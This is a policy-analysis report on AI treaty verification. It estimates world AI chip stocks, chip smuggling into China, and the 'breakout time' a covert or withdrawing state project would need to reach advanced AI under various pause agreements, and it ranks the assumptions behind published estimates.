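According to Epoch AI, the computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023, during the boom that followed ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. An earlier fit to all the data since 2022 gave 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

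These totals are approximate. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the median. *AI Chip Sales* counts chips delivered, some of which are not yet installed, and does not subtract chips that owners have retired. It covers only five designers, and only Nvidia and Google before 2024.

The errors are also large compared with any stock a state would try to hide. A 10% error in the total for September 2026 would be more than four million H100-equivalents, ten times the size of a hidden stock of 1%. Public sales estimates therefore can't show whether 1% of the world's chips are missing. Inspectors would need the manufacturers' own records of each chip.

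China's own chip production is a particular problem for these estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei now supplies more of the country's AI compute than Nvidia does, at least on paper specifications. Foreign companies' sales records do not cover Huawei's chips, and Epoch AI warns readers not to take its error ranges for them too literally. The quantities are still modest. Epoch AI's medians for Huawei come to about 530,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, and its *Geopolitics of AI* gives a forecast that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

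According to Epoch AI, customs records suggest that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave older figures of 75% for the United States and 15% for China, but those were shares of the supercomputers in one dataset, so the difference doesn't show that China's share fell.

Applying the newer shares to the September 2026 total gives about 31 million H100-equivalents for the United States and about 4 million for China. Berg and Ho had projected 27 million for a US national project at the end of 2027. The United States may already have passed that figure, though their calculation used only Nvidia's revenue.

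If a state openly leaves an agreement, its breakout time depends on the national total of chips. Ten per cent of the stock at the end of 2023 was about 160,000 H100-equivalents, which would have taken ten weeks to complete the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run. Four million H100-equivalents would take about three days.

### Plan A's 200 million

Plan A assumes a world stock of 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The stock would only have to double every year from its September 2026 level of 43 million to get there. If it kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would pass 200 million in the spring of 2028 and reach about 370 million by the start of 2029. At the 2.25-fold rate in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, it would reach about 270 million by the start of 2029.

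200 million is below the trend, but the gap is reasonable given that growth has already slowed and data centres are taking longer to build. The current stock is uncertain, but even if the true figure for September 2026 were a third lower, the trend would still lead to about 250 million.

The effect of a larger world stock on Plan A depends on whether the covert project grows with it. The comments on *Additional research for Plan A* quote a range of 0.1 to 1.4% for the share of the world's compute that China could hide. If that range still holds with a world stock of 370 million H100-equivalents, the most China could hide rises from 2.8 million to 5.2 million. If the covert project instead stays at 500,000 H100-equivalents, as in the scenario, its share of the world's stock falls from 0.25% to 0.14%.

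### A fixed share or a fixed number

Whether a bigger chip stock helps a treaty violator depends on how many chips inspectors miss. If they miss a fixed share of all chips, the hidden compute grows as fast as the world's. If they miss a fixed number, the hidden compute stays the same while everyone else's grows. The table compares a hidden stock of 1% of all chips with one of 500,000 H100-equivalents.

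| Date | World stock | 1% of it | Time for a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run on the 1% | 500,000 as a share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 1.6 million | 16,000 | 2 years | 32% |
| End of 2024 | 6.9 million | 69,000 | 6 months | 7% |
| End of 2025 | 21 million | 210,000 | 8 weeks | 2.4% |
| September 2026 | 43 million | 430,000 | 4 weeks | 1.2% |
| Start of 2029, Plan A | 200 million | 2 million | 6 days | 0.25% |
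| Start of 2029, on trend | 370 million | 3.7 million | 3 days | 0.14% |

In 2023 nobody could have hidden 500,000 H100-equivalents, because that was almost a third of all the AI chips in the world. The largest single data centre had only about 80,000 in August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The size of the largest data centre reached 300,000 in June 2025 and has been doubling every seven months, so it probably passed 500,000 around the end of that year.

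A violator that hides a fixed share of the chip stock has more compute as the stock grows. A hidden 1% would have grown 27-fold between the end of 2023 and September 2026. At Gan's research elasticity of 0.5, a project using it could do research about five times as fast, not counting any help from better algorithms. It would not gain on its rivals, though, because their compute would also have grown 27-fold.

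If an estimate assumes the violator has a fixed number of chips, growth in the world's chip stock leaves the violator's compute unchanged but weakens its position relative to rivals. In September 2026, the rest of the world has about 85 times the compute of a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents. On Plan A's figures, that ratio would rise to 400 in 2029. If everyone put the same fraction of their compute into research, the elasticity of 0.5 implies that the rest of the world could move nine times as fast as the project in 2026 and 20 times as fast in 2029.

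That advantage matters only if the other side finds the project and can restart in time. It does not reassure MIRI, which worries about the number of hidden chips as well as their share. The share may fall only because the world has built more data centres.

Which pattern is more realistic probably depends on whether an agreement is in force. Before an agreement starts, the number of untracked chips is likely to grow with the market, because a larger market has more resellers, more buyers and more gaps in the records. Once new chips go straight from monitored factories to inspected data centres, a covert project has to rely on the chips it already has, so the size of its hidden stock depends largely on when the agreement began.

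Even that reserve may not be fixed for a state limited by buildings, electricity or money instead of chips, because newer chips do more with less. On Epoch AI's figures, one Nvidia B200 has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s:

| 500,000 H100-equivalents | As H100s | As B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 500,000 | 198,000 |
| Cost of the chips | $12.5 billion | $7.3 billion |
| Maximum power of the chips | 350 megawatts | 240 megawatts |

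The data centres would draw roughly twice the power of the chips alone. A state that could hide a given number of megawatts could hide about 50% more compute with B200s than with H100s, but it would have to get the B200s before the factories came under monitoring.

### Chips that have already gone missing

Smuggling into China offers some evidence on how untracked stocks grow, since smugglers also have to hide chips from the people counting them. IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early report from a US think tank, found that smuggling was already happening "to a limited extent" and could grow.

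The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. Part of its evidence was 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that sellers advertised implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, although CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable.

Two later estimates extend the count to 2025, one from the newsletter ChinaTalk (*How Much Compute Does China Have?*) and one from Epoch AI. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets, from Epoch AI's comparison.

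| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | None | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI used much of the CNAS method for one half of its own estimate.

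One half of Epoch AI's estimate of chips diverted to China counts sellers there and multiplies by the volume each one handles, which gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents. The other half starts from indictments and press investigations of chips that left legitimate supply chains. These cases, most of them unproven in court, add up to almost 300,000. Epoch AI then guesses what fraction of diversion becomes public, with a median of 25% and a 90% range of 10 to 80%. The available evidence does little to narrow that range. After further adjustments for false reports and for chips that never reached China, this half gives about 530,000.

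Two cases account for about 90% of the alleged total. In one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. In the other, Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed appeared to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. Without them, the public record would contain only about 30,000 H100-equivalents. An estimate of hidden chips can evidently be far too low until someone uncovers one large operation.

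Trade statistics also suggest chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, some of which may also appear in the other evidence.

Epoch AI's median estimates fit smuggling as a fixed share of world chip sales better than as a fixed number of chips. Smugglers moved about three times as many H100-equivalents in 2025 as in 2024, but world sales also rose, from 5.3 million to about 14 million, so the smuggled share was about 3% in both years. This is weak evidence, because the ranges allow shares from about 1% to 8% in 2024 and from 1% to 9% in 2025. The United States also restricted sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025, which increased demand for smuggled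 chips regardless of the size of the world's stock.

Three per cent is more than twice the top of Plan A's range for the share of the world's chips that China could hide. But the 3% counts all smuggled chips, and most of those probably went to ordinary companies, whose data centres inspectors could find. Plan A's range also assumes that the United States enforces the plan's policies competently. Still, if 3% of the world's chips kept escaping export controls until 2029, the total would be six million using Plan A's figure for the world's stock, or 11 million if the stock grew on trend. Inspectors would then have to recover at least three-quarters of the smuggled chips to leave only 1.5 million hidden, which is Plan A's median estimate.

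### What a later start changes

Inspectors would have between five and nine times as much compute to locate if a treaty began at the start of 2029 instead of September 2026. Most of it would be easy to find. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But the compute outside those companies, which inspectors would have to search, grew from about 0.9 million H100-equivalents to about six million over the same period.

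The hidden reserve would probably be larger too. At 1% of the stock, it would grow from 430,000 H100-equivalents to between 2 million and 3.7 million. With an elasticity of 0.5, research using the reserve would go two to three times as fast.

Third, the agreement would freeze the frontier at a higher level. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, it would grow another 24-fold by the start of 2029. The hidden reserve would grow more slowly, so a covert project that had to repeat the latest training run from scratch would need three to five times as long as in 2026. A violator that already had the latest model, or stole it, would skip that work and start closer to the finish, where progress is fastest in Gan's full-speed scenario. If the chip stock kept growing after the agreement began,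 the time needed to catch up with a halted leader would also keep shrinking.

Delay would matter less if governments started tracking chips before they agreed on anything else. Baker recommended in 2023 that they build a partial verification system early and close its gaps later. If 3% of the chips sold up to September 2026 had escaped tracking and none did afterwards, the untracked stock would stay at about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, or 0.65% of Plan A's total for 2029. If 3% kept escaping, the untracked stock would reach six million by 2029.

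## Which assumptions produce the spread

The published estimates range from less than a day to 2,000 years. Most of that spread comes from differences in what the estimates measure, as the table shows.

| Regime | Author and date | Starting point | Finish line | Violator's compute | Result | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement, US halts alone | AI Futures Project, August 2026 | China, 4 to 8 months behind | The halted leader's level | All of China's chips | About 12 months | Judgment |
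| No agreement, US halts alone | MIRI, November 2025 | The nearest Chinese company | The halted leader's level | Its own chips | 6 months | Judgment |
| Only the US and China halt | MIRI, November 2025 | Developers elsewhere | The halted leaders' level | Their own chips | A couple of years | Judgment |
| Cap of 16 chips per unmonitored site | Derived from MIRI's terms, November 2025 | Training from scratch | One run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents | 2,000 years, or 8 if algorithms keep improving threefold a year | Implied |
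| Chips and factories dismantled | MIRI, November 2025 | No chips and no factories | A new chip supply and data centres | None | Ten years or longer | Judgment |
| Heavy limits on the chip supply | A participant in the debate over Plan A, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 15 to 30 years gained | Guess |
| Inspected data centres, secret cheating | AI Futures Project, as reported on Astral Codex Ten, July 2026 | About a year before the Automated Coder | Decisive strategic advantage | 1.5% of chips | More than a decade | Forecast from a model |
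| Inspected data centres, secret cheating | A reader of *AI 2040*, July 2026 | Early 2030 in the scenario | Top-expert-dominating AI | 500,000 H100-equivalents | 13 years | Implied |
| Inspected data centres, open collapse | Davidson, 2026 | Just short of an intelligence explosion | The end of the explosion | All declared chips | 2 weeks in 2033, under a day in 2040 | Illustration |
| Pause while compute grows | Gan, November 2026 | 6 months behind the Automated Coder | The leader's level | A full national programme | 12 months, or 5.7 after two years of pause | Model fitted to a judgment |
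| Pause while compute grows | From Gan's equations | 6 months behind the Automated Coder | Top-expert-dominating AI | A full national programme | 4 years | Implied |
| Pause with adjustable limits | A proposal of September 2026 | The best permitted model | Self-improving AI, or AI that enables a bioweapon attack | Whatever the limits allow | 2 to 3 years | Target |

Six of the 12 rows depend on the AI Futures Project. Gan took his 12-month catch-up time from the project, so his number does not confirm the project's figure. Davidson's durations also depend on one of the project's estimates. MIRI's figures are more independent.

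The figure of more than a decade is how long a cheat would need if governments adopted Plan A and enforced it well.

### One equation for every regime

No published work appears to apply a single model to all of these regimes. The calculation below does so as an illustration. It uses Gan's equation for AI progress, but the application to other regimes is this report's own.

Gan measures capability, F, on a scale from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. He assumes that research with the same compute runs ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom. With an elasticity of 0.5, a project's monthly progress is

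0.01235 × 10^F × √r

where r is the project's compute divided by the compute that everyone was using for AI research when the race stopped. On Plan A's figures for early 2029, that is 100 million H100-equivalents, half of the world's stock. If the project's compute stays constant, the time from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI is

31.65 months / √r

With r equal to 1, the formula gives 31.65 months, compared with 18 months in Gan's full-speed scenario, where compute doubles every six months. Starting halfway up the scale reduces the numerator to 7.6 months.

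| Violator | H100-equivalents | Years from the Automated Coder | Years from halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site at MIRI's cap | 16 | 6,600 | 1,600 |
| Kokotajlo's example if the chip supply were dismantled | 100,000 | 83 | 20 |
| Plan A, bottom of the range for hidden chips | 200,000 | 59 | 14 |
| Plan A, the scenario's covert project | 500,000 | 37 | 9 |
| Plan A, median before detection | 1.5 million | 22 | 5 |
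| Plan A, top of the range | 2.8 million | 16 | 4 |
| Open withdrawal with a fifth of the world's chips | 40 million | 4 | 1 |

The equation supports the claim that a covert project would need more than a decade, provided it starts no further along than the Automated Coder. The scenario's covert project needs nine years if it starts halfway up the scale. Rodriguez and Cox describe Plan A as roughly a decade of slower development, so a project that starts halfway up could finish before the plan ends.

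The calculation behind the longest durations in the table assumes that no new methods leak to the violator and that its chips never wear out, so these durations are not forecasts. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimates that an agreement has a few decades at most before a university laboratory's hardware might be enough to train dangerous AI, so a result of 59 years is not a guarantee.

Gan wrote the equation for a single leading developer, but the calculation uses the world's research compute as its baseline, which treats all companies as one project. Companies duplicate one another's work, so the world's 100 million chips produce less progress than one developer could get from them. The calculation therefore probably underestimates the covert project's speed.

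This may be why the equation gives 37 years for 500,000 chips, whereas the dates the reader took from the scenario imply 13. A member of the Plan A team has said that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute the leading developers had before the deal. With r set to 1/30, the equation gives 14 years.

But a faster takeoff would explain the difference equally well. Companies in the scenario's racing branch need only about nine months to get from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI, and refitting the equation to nine months also gives 14 years. Making both changes gives about five years. Reproducing the published figure with this equation therefore doesn't show that the figure is right.

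The same team member estimated a roughly 10% chance that a covert project reaches top-expert-dominating AI undetected before 2040. The chance that it gets there by then, detected or not, must be at least as high. So the team's modelling allows some chance of a breakout in under ten years.

### Why a similar violator takes four years

Gan's follower runs a whole national programme, but it may be no stronger a violator than Plan A's covert project. In his model, the follower's own research is so slow that 1.7% of the leader's compute would be enough to match it. The same share of Plan A's 100 million chips is 1.7 million, which is within the range that China might hide.

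The two violators therefore start with similar research power. Gan's follower reaches the leader's level in 12 months because it can copy the leader's methods. It needs about four years to reach top-expert-dominating AI, with the leader frozen throughout. If its compute never grew, reaching that level would take about 21 years. The more advanced target multiplies the time by four, and removing compute growth multiplies it by another five.

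Growth has a similar effect on Plan A's covert project. If its stock of 500,000 chips doubled every six months, the project would need less than five years instead of 37. It would need about seven years if the stock grew 2.25-fold annually, the rate AI 2027 projected for the world's stock.

Controlling new chips matters more than searching thoroughly for old ones. If inspectors found half of a chip stock that was doubling every six months, they would delay the project by only about six months, whereas finding half of a stock that could not grow would add 15 years.

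### The assumptions ranked

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Except where noted, the violator has a constant 500,000 H100-equivalents, starts at the Automated Coder and aims for top-expert-dominating AI. The ranges come from values in the published debate.

| Assumption | Range | Time to finish | Longest divided by shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish line | One run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or top-expert-dominating AI | 23 days to 37 years | 590 |
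| Violator's compute | 200,000 to 40 million chips | 4 to 59 years | 14 |
| Growth of that compute | None, or doubling every six months | 5 to 37 years | 8 |
| Starting capability | The Automated Coder, or halfway up the scale | 9 to 37 years | 4.2 |
| Research elasticity | 0.5 to 0.7 | 37 to 138 years | 3.7 |
| Length of a full-speed takeoff | 9 to 18 months | 14 to 37 years | 2.7 |
| Leakage of algorithms | A tenth to half of the usual rate | 9 to 20 years | 2.3 |

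The choice of finish line contributes far more to the spread than any other assumption in the table, and it is the only one that could change an estimate from weeks to decades. A breakout time quoted without its finish line is therefore missing the most important fact about it.

The violator's compute ranks second among the assumptions because its range includes open withdrawal. Covert projects alone range from 200,000 to 2.8 million chips, which changes the breakout time by a factor of only 3.7 because the equation takes the square root of compute. Whether a state could hide 0.5% or 1.5% of the world's chips therefore matters less than it seems to, unless the hidden stock can grow.

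Starting capability affects breakout time unevenly. A project that began a year before the Automated Coder, as in Plan A, would need about 47 years instead of 37. One that began three-quarters of the way up the scale would need only three years. In a full-speed race, companies would cross the last quarter of the scale in little more than a month, so a government that signed slightly too late could lose most of the breakout time it expected.

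The steepness comes from Gan's assumption that AI makes research ten times as productive by the end. He chose that number rather than measuring it. With a smaller increase, the starting point would matter less.

The elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to Davidson's rate. For each value, the equation was refitted so that a full-speed takeoff still lasts 18 months. A higher elasticity makes a covert project slower, so assuming too high a value is the dangerous error. At 0.3, the project would finish in about ten years.

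Leakage ranks last only because its range is limited to cases in which regulators succeed in slowing algorithmic progress. In the calculation, a published method that halves the compute needed has the same effect as doubling the covert project's chips. If algorithms improved threefold a year and all of the improvement leaked, the project would finish in under six years, compared with 37 years with no leakage. That ratio of almost seven would rank leakage above starting capability.

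Leakage matters less when the leader has stopped research and produces nothing new to copy. Under Plan A, research continues in public for years, so a covert project would keep receiving new methods.

### What the evidence says about elasticity

Nobody has measured either value in the debate. Gan assumed 0.5 and left it out of the inputs he varied one at a time. Davidson's 0.7 rests on an estimate of how compute would speed up an intelligence explosion, which nobody has observed.

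Recent trends provide a rough check on the elasticity. The world's stock of AI chips grew about sixfold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. If research compute grew in proportion, an elasticity of 0.5 implies that research at a given level of difficulty became about two and a half times as fast. Yet Epoch AI's capabilities index rose at a fairly steady 14 points a year over roughly the same period.

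One explanation is that the elasticity is low. Another is that progress became harder as fast as compute grew, so developers needed all the extra chips to maintain the same pace. The index may also measure progress unevenly, since nobody knows whether 14 points represent the same amount of progress at different levels. The trend is consistent with all three explanations, but only the first would shorten a covert project's breakout time.

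Comparing countries doesn't settle the matter either. Chinese developers have stayed within several months of American ones with much less compute. That could mean that research doesn't need much compute, or that Chinese developers copied what they would otherwise have had to discover. We can't use Gan's estimate of how much the follower copies to tell which is right, because he assumed an elasticity of 0.5 to derive it.

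AI companies could produce better evidence by giving similar teams different amounts of compute and comparing how quickly they improve a model. The result still might not apply to a project with half a per cent of the usual chips, because some experiments only work at large scale.

How much AI already speeds up research is also uncertain. In the *AI 2040* scenario, which does not measure the speed-up, AI makes research only 1.2 times as fast in 2027, but five times as fast when the Automated Coder arrives. Epoch AI's index has risen steadily, with no sign of a large speed-up so far, although the growing difficulty of research could be hiding one.

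The September 2026 proposal describes the speed-up as already significant and predicts that, at the current pace, AI will be able to improve itself without human help within one or two years. If this is right, an agreement signed now would start close to the steep part of the scale, and a covert project would need far less time than an estimate based on today's research speed suggests.

### Choosing the breakout time first

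The September 2026 proposal would choose a breakout time first and then adjust the limits on chips and permitted models to achieve it, much as negotiators of the Iran deal worked from a target of one year. Most treaty drafts instead set a limit on chips or training runs, and the breakout time follows from it.

The author proposes a target breakout time of two to three years because he wants to be confident that the true figure is at least one year. He chose one year because institutions react slowly and many hold top-level meetings only once a year, but he admits that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. If the true figure turned out to be a third of the target, aiming for three years would still leave one year, while aiming for one would leave only four months.

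Regulators would tighten the limits when circumstances changed. If a more efficient training method leaked, regulators might order companies to delete the most capable permitted model and go back to its predecessor. If someone released an open-weight model above the permitted level, regulators would lower the chip limit, because nobody could withdraw the model.

The proposal assumes that chips and permitted capability can be traded off against each other. For example, it suggests that a pause with GPT-6 as the best permitted model might have about the same breakout time as one with the weaker Fable 5.0 and twice the chips.

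Gan derives a trade-off of this kind for a follower that can't copy the leader. In his main example, an agreement is possible only if the leader is at least 11.6 months ahead of a follower with equal compute, 7.3 months ahead of one with half as much, or 4.9 months ahead of one with a quarter. Copying complicates the trade-off because it shrinks a gap in capability but not a gap in chips.

The illustrative equation also supports the principle. The table gives the constant amount of compute a violator would need to reach top-expert-dominating AI in two or three years.

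| Best permitted model | H100-equivalents for three years | H100-equivalents for two years |
|---|---|---|
| The Automated Coder | 77 million | 174 million |
| Halfway up the scale | 4.5 million | 10 million |
| Three-quarters of the way up | 580,000 | 1.3 million |

However, how much older a model must be to offset a doubling of chips depends heavily on how capable the best permitted model is. If that model is halfway up the scale, regulators can allow twice the chips by falling back to a model about six weeks older. If it is at the Automated Coder level, they would have to fall back about two years. GPT-6 and Fable 5.0 both existed in September 2026, so the difference between them is unlikely to offset a doubling of chips unless AI is already well past the Automated Coder.

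Open-weight models also limit how far regulators can roll back AI capabilities. The proposal puts these models six to eight months behind the best closed models, so deleting closed models can't set violators back further than that. A setback of that size would allow only 1.3 to 1.4 times as many chips at the Automated Coder level, compared with seven to nine times as many halfway up the scale.

The chip limit needed depends heavily on the author's assumed timeline. If self-improving AI is one year away at full speed, with compute doubling every six months, stopping the growth of compute would extend this to about 17 months. To extend it to three years, regulators would have to limit a violator to 23% of the compute now used at the frontier. If self-improving AI is two years away, stopping growth would extend the time to more than four years, and regulators wouldn't need to take away any chips.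 The author considers both cases plausible.

A second difficulty is deciding which violator the target should apply to. The proposal would limit how many chips one organisation may hold, but a government could seize the chips of every organisation on its territory. A government with 40 million H100-equivalents and a model halfway up the scale would need about 12 months to reach top-expert-dominating AI, even if a company within the limit would need three years. Lowering the limit for each company wouldn't slow the government unless it also reduced the country's total.

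The margin for error may also be too small. A three-year target leaves at least one year only if the estimate is too high by a factor of three or less. If regulators thought the best permitted model was at the Automated Coder level when it was actually halfway up the scale, three years would become less than nine months. For a covert project with 500,000 chips, an elasticity of 0.3 instead of 0.5 would shorten the time by a further factor of 3.7. To be sure of one year despite both mistakes, regulators would have to aim for about 15 years.
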